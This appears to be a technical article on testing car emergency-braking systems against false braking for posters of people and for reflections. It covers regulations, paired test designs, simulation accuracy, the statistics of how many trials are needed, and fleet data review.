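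UN Regulation 152 covers AEB in cars and vans in many other countries. Its introduction, in the copy published by MarkLines, states that real-world conditions should not cause so much false braking that drivers switch the system off, but it gives no numerical limit.

An annex to the regulation contains false-reaction scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan pointed out in 2019 that these came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways and that nobody had checked whether they suited light vehicles in towns. Japan also questioned a provision that the system "shall not provide a collision warning" when no collision is imminent, a stricter limit than the American one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* dates a revision of the scenarios to September 2021. Its summary does not mention images of people, but it does not list the scenarios either.

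According to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*, the country's first mandatory AEB standard for light vehicles takes effect on 1 January 2028 and increases the number of false-response tests from two to five. One of the earlier two used a metal plate in the lane. The summary does not describe the five scenarios or their pass limits.

A general clause in the Chinese standard *GB 39901-2025* (2025) does little to prevent braking for posters. It requires the system to be active when it detects an imminent collision with a pedestrian and on standby when it detects no hazard. Read literally, the clause lets a system brake for a poster it mistakes for a pedestrian, because the system has detected a hazard.

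Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has used its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) since January 2026. Every scenario in the protocol is a collision that will happen unless the car or driver acts, so the scenarios measure missed hazards rather than false alarms. The protocol also has "robustness layers", which add complexity to the basic tests. A poster of a person behind the dummy would suit such a layer, but a poster on its own would need a new kind of scenario, in which the car should do nothing.

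### A paired test for posters

A paired test repeats the same approach with and without a person. The poster stands beside the lane, facing the car, far enough out that the car can pass without slowing. Testers then compare three set-ups:

1. The poster stands alone, and the car should drive past without braking hard.
2. A dummy starts in front of the same poster and walks into the lane, and the car should stop. Testers repeat this with the dummy at several distances from the poster, from almost touching it to 2 metres away.
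3. The dummy makes the same walk without the poster, which shows how the car normally responds.

A run with a blank panel is also worth adding. If the car brakes for that too, the picture isn't the cause.

A system that ignores everyone near a poster would pass a test that uses only posters. The table compares three invented systems. A system passes a pair of tests if it ignores the poster alone and brakes for the dummy in front of the same poster.

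| System | Ignores poster alone | Brakes for dummy in front of poster | Brakes for dummy alone | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every figure within 2 m of a poster | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Brakes for every figure | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Usually tells them apart | 90% | 99% | 100% | About 89% |

The first system would pass every test if testers presented posters and dummies only separately, because its fault appears only when both are present.

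The share of pairs passed helps catch such systems, but it gives both errors equal weight. A system that ignored 99% of posters but braked for only 90% of people would also pass about 89% of pairs, and would be far more dangerous. Testers should therefore report the two error rates separately.

Testers should also compare when the car starts to brake. Once deceleration has exceeded 3 metres per second squared, Euro NCAP goes back to the point where it first passed 1 and counts that as the start of braking. If the car brakes a sixth of a second later with the poster present than without it, the filter has taken five frames. In the earlier example at 50 km/h, that delay turned a stop just short of a person into an impact at 20 km/h.

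The camera software must also report the poster as a person during the approach. If it never does, the car has passed the test without using its filter, perhaps because the poster was poorly printed. Testers need the car's detection log to know which runs tested the filter.

A dummy is a substitute for a person, and developers could tune a system to recognise the standard ones. Testers can make this harder by changing the dummy's clothes, pose and size between runs and by using posters the developers have never seen.

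### A paired test for reflections

To test reflections, a parked van hides the dummy from the car's direct view, but the dummy is visible in a pane of glass. The formula for the virtual image gives the reflection's expected position, so testers can tell whether the software has reported the reflection or something else.

| Set-up | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Pane alone | No braking |
| Dummy visible in the pane, staying put | No hard braking for the reflection, but a record that someone may be nearby |
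| The same dummy steps into the road | Braking at least as early as with the pane covered |
| The dummy steps into the road with the pane covered | Braking in time to stop, if the dummy appears early enough |

A system that deletes every reflection would pass the run in which the dummy stays put. When the dummy steps out, however, the software might link the real figure to the reflection it has just rejected and ignore the figure too. Comparing braking times with the reflecting pane visible and covered would reveal this. A system that makes good use of the reflection might start to slow before the dummy comes into direct view.

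One test in the American standard is a suitable starting point. A child dummy walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked dummy cars while the test car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. Adding an angled pane farther along the road would bring the dummy's reflection into the car's view before the dummy itself.

Testers should also put a dummy behind clear glass, as in a bus shelter, and have it step round the end of the pane. Otherwise, a system could pass the tests by ignoring everything that appears behind glass.

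### What to vary

A filter that works for one poster on a sunny afternoon may fail for another at dusk. The main things to change are:

- Size: the posters should include life-size figures, which pass a height check.
- Distance: the gap between the dummy and the poster matters as well as the distance to the car.
- Angle: a poster at an angle can be harder to reject than one facing the camera, as Gomez-Donoso and colleagues found.
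- Light: the American pedestrian tests use daylight of at least 2,000 lux or darkness of at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets.
- Speed: a faster car has to classify the figure from farther away.
- Movement: the car should pass a moving bus with a poster on it in the next lane, and a dummy should sometimes walk out from behind the bus.

The faster a car is going, the larger the gap between a person and a poster behind them must be for stereo cameras to separate the two in time. At the distance where a car at 50 km/h must start braking, the cameras in the earlier example can measure a gap as small as about 30 centimetres. At 80 km/h, that smallest gap grows to about 1.5 metres. A test that always put the dummy 2 metres in front of the poster would miss the smaller gaps that these cameras can't measure in time.

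Testing one picture at three sizes, four gaps, three angles, three light levels and four speeds gives 432 combinations, and changing the picture or adding a bus creates more. A test track can cover only some of them, so developers also use simulation.

### What a simulator has to get right

China's new standard includes a mandatory appendix on simulation tests. For images of people, a simulator is useful only if its errors don't change the result. A simulated print of a person needs enough detail to fool the detector at the distances where a real print would, and the simulated lidar must return points that lie on a flat surface.

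Reflections are harder to simulate. To save computing time, some graphics software reflects only what is visible in the frame, so a pedestrian hidden behind a van would have no reflection in a shop window. Other software uses a view of the surroundings recorded from a single point, which puts the reflection in the wrong place as the car moves. Tracing rays of light from the camera to the glass and on to the person avoids both errors.

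The lidar model has to follow the same path. If it stops each pulse at the first surface, it will detect the pane and miss the reflected person. It should instead trace the pulse on to the person, add up the whole distance and reduce the signal each time the pulse meets the glass. For ordinary windows, it also has to send part of the pulse through the glass.

The simulated camera and lidar must show the reflection in the same place. In the earlier example with a pane at 45°, both should place the person straight ahead, and the lidar should measure a distance of 21 metres. If only the camera showed the reflection, the software could reject it because the sensor data didn't match, which wouldn't work on a real street.

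Developers can check simple cases like this by calculation, then repeat some of the track tests in the simulator. If the filter discards the dummy at a gap of 30 centimetres on the track but never in simulation, the simulator is too easy. Agreement on a few track tests does not guarantee agreement elsewhere, so the repeated tests should include difficult cases, such as shallow angles and wet glass.

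### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system wrongly discards a person with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no wrong discards in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For small p, it is approximately

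p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a system wrongly discards fewer than one person in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Small tests prove very little. Five runs without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 45%. At five minutes per run, a track team could feasibly complete 3,000 runs in 250 hours, but 30,000 would take more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

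The test for needless braking can be much shorter because a higher failure rate is acceptable. About 300 passes without needless braking are enough to show that posters cause it on fewer than 1% of passes.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. If a system's true rate of wrong discards is one in 10,000, ten times better than the target of one in 1,000, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. Testers can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows some failures.

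| Wrong discards allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

If the test allows one failure in 4,750 trials, the same good system fails the test only about 8% of the time. Testers must choose the rule before they start. If they extend a 3,000-trial test after seeing a failure, a bad system gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% figure no longer holds. They should also investigate any failure, since it may reveal a situation in which the system fails every time.

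### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in 25 approaches of four seconds each. If the same dummy stands in front of the same poster throughout, those frames are nearly identical, and a system that gets one right will probably get the next one right for the same reason.

Statisticians use a formula to estimate how many independent trials such data are worth:

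effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of frames, m is the number in each approach, and ρ measures how similar the results within an approach are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 3,000 frames, 120 frames per approach and a ρ of 0.5, the data are equivalent to about 50 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 frames were independent.

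Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the 25 approaches as independent although they all use the same poster and dummy. Repeating a simulation 3,000 times with the same digital pedestrian has the same problem. To support a claim about people in general, testers need many combinations of person, picture and place.

Repeated passes do help to test a limit on errors at a single poster. Under the draft requirement given earlier, no image may cause unnecessary braking on more than one pass in 20. For each poster, 59 passes under varied conditions without unnecessary braking would be enough to show that the vehicle meets this limit.

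Testers should run most of the trials in the conditions where they expect the filter to fail most often, and report those results separately. If they instead spread 3,000 clean trials evenly over four gaps between dummy and poster, each gap gets only 750, so the upper bound on the rate of wrong discards at the smallest gap is 0.4%. The rate for people standing close to a poster could therefore be much higher than the average.

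### What road data can add

Cars on the road pass far more posters, windows and people than a test team can arrange. Recordings from these cars also show how many images a car passes for each real person, and this ratio strongly affects whether a filter is worth using.

Fleets usually save recordings after a crash or hard braking. This captures needless stops but misses most cases where the car mistakes a real person for an image, because if the person steps back, the car neither crashes nor brakes hard. The car therefore needs to log every figure it rejects, with the camera frames, the distance measurements and the reason for the decision. It should keep recording for several seconds afterwards.

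Those later seconds often show whether the decision was right. A figure that looked flat at 40 metres may look clearly three-dimensional at 10, or may walk away from the poster behind it. For a discarded reflection, software can check whether a person later appears near the position the mirror formula predicts. If a driver brakes hard just after the software discards a figure, that is another reason to examine the recording.

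Developers can collect this evidence before the filter affects how the car drives. The filter runs in the background and records which figures it would have discarded, while the car continues to treat every figure as a person. Developers can then find the filter's mistakes without exposing anyone to them.

Reviewers should check a random sample of discards as well as the suspicious ones, or they will not know how common the errors are. They should also divide the number of people discarded by the number of people the fleet met, rather than by the total number of discards, so they need to count the people the software kept as well. Suppose a fleet meets 9,000 images and 1,000 people, and the filter discards 7,800 of the images and 10 of the people. The filter has discarded 1% of the people, although people make up only 0.13% of the discarded figures.

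A log of discarded detections doesn't include people the detector never reported. To find them, developers need to search the recordings for people that another sensor detected, or that the camera detected only when the car was much closer.
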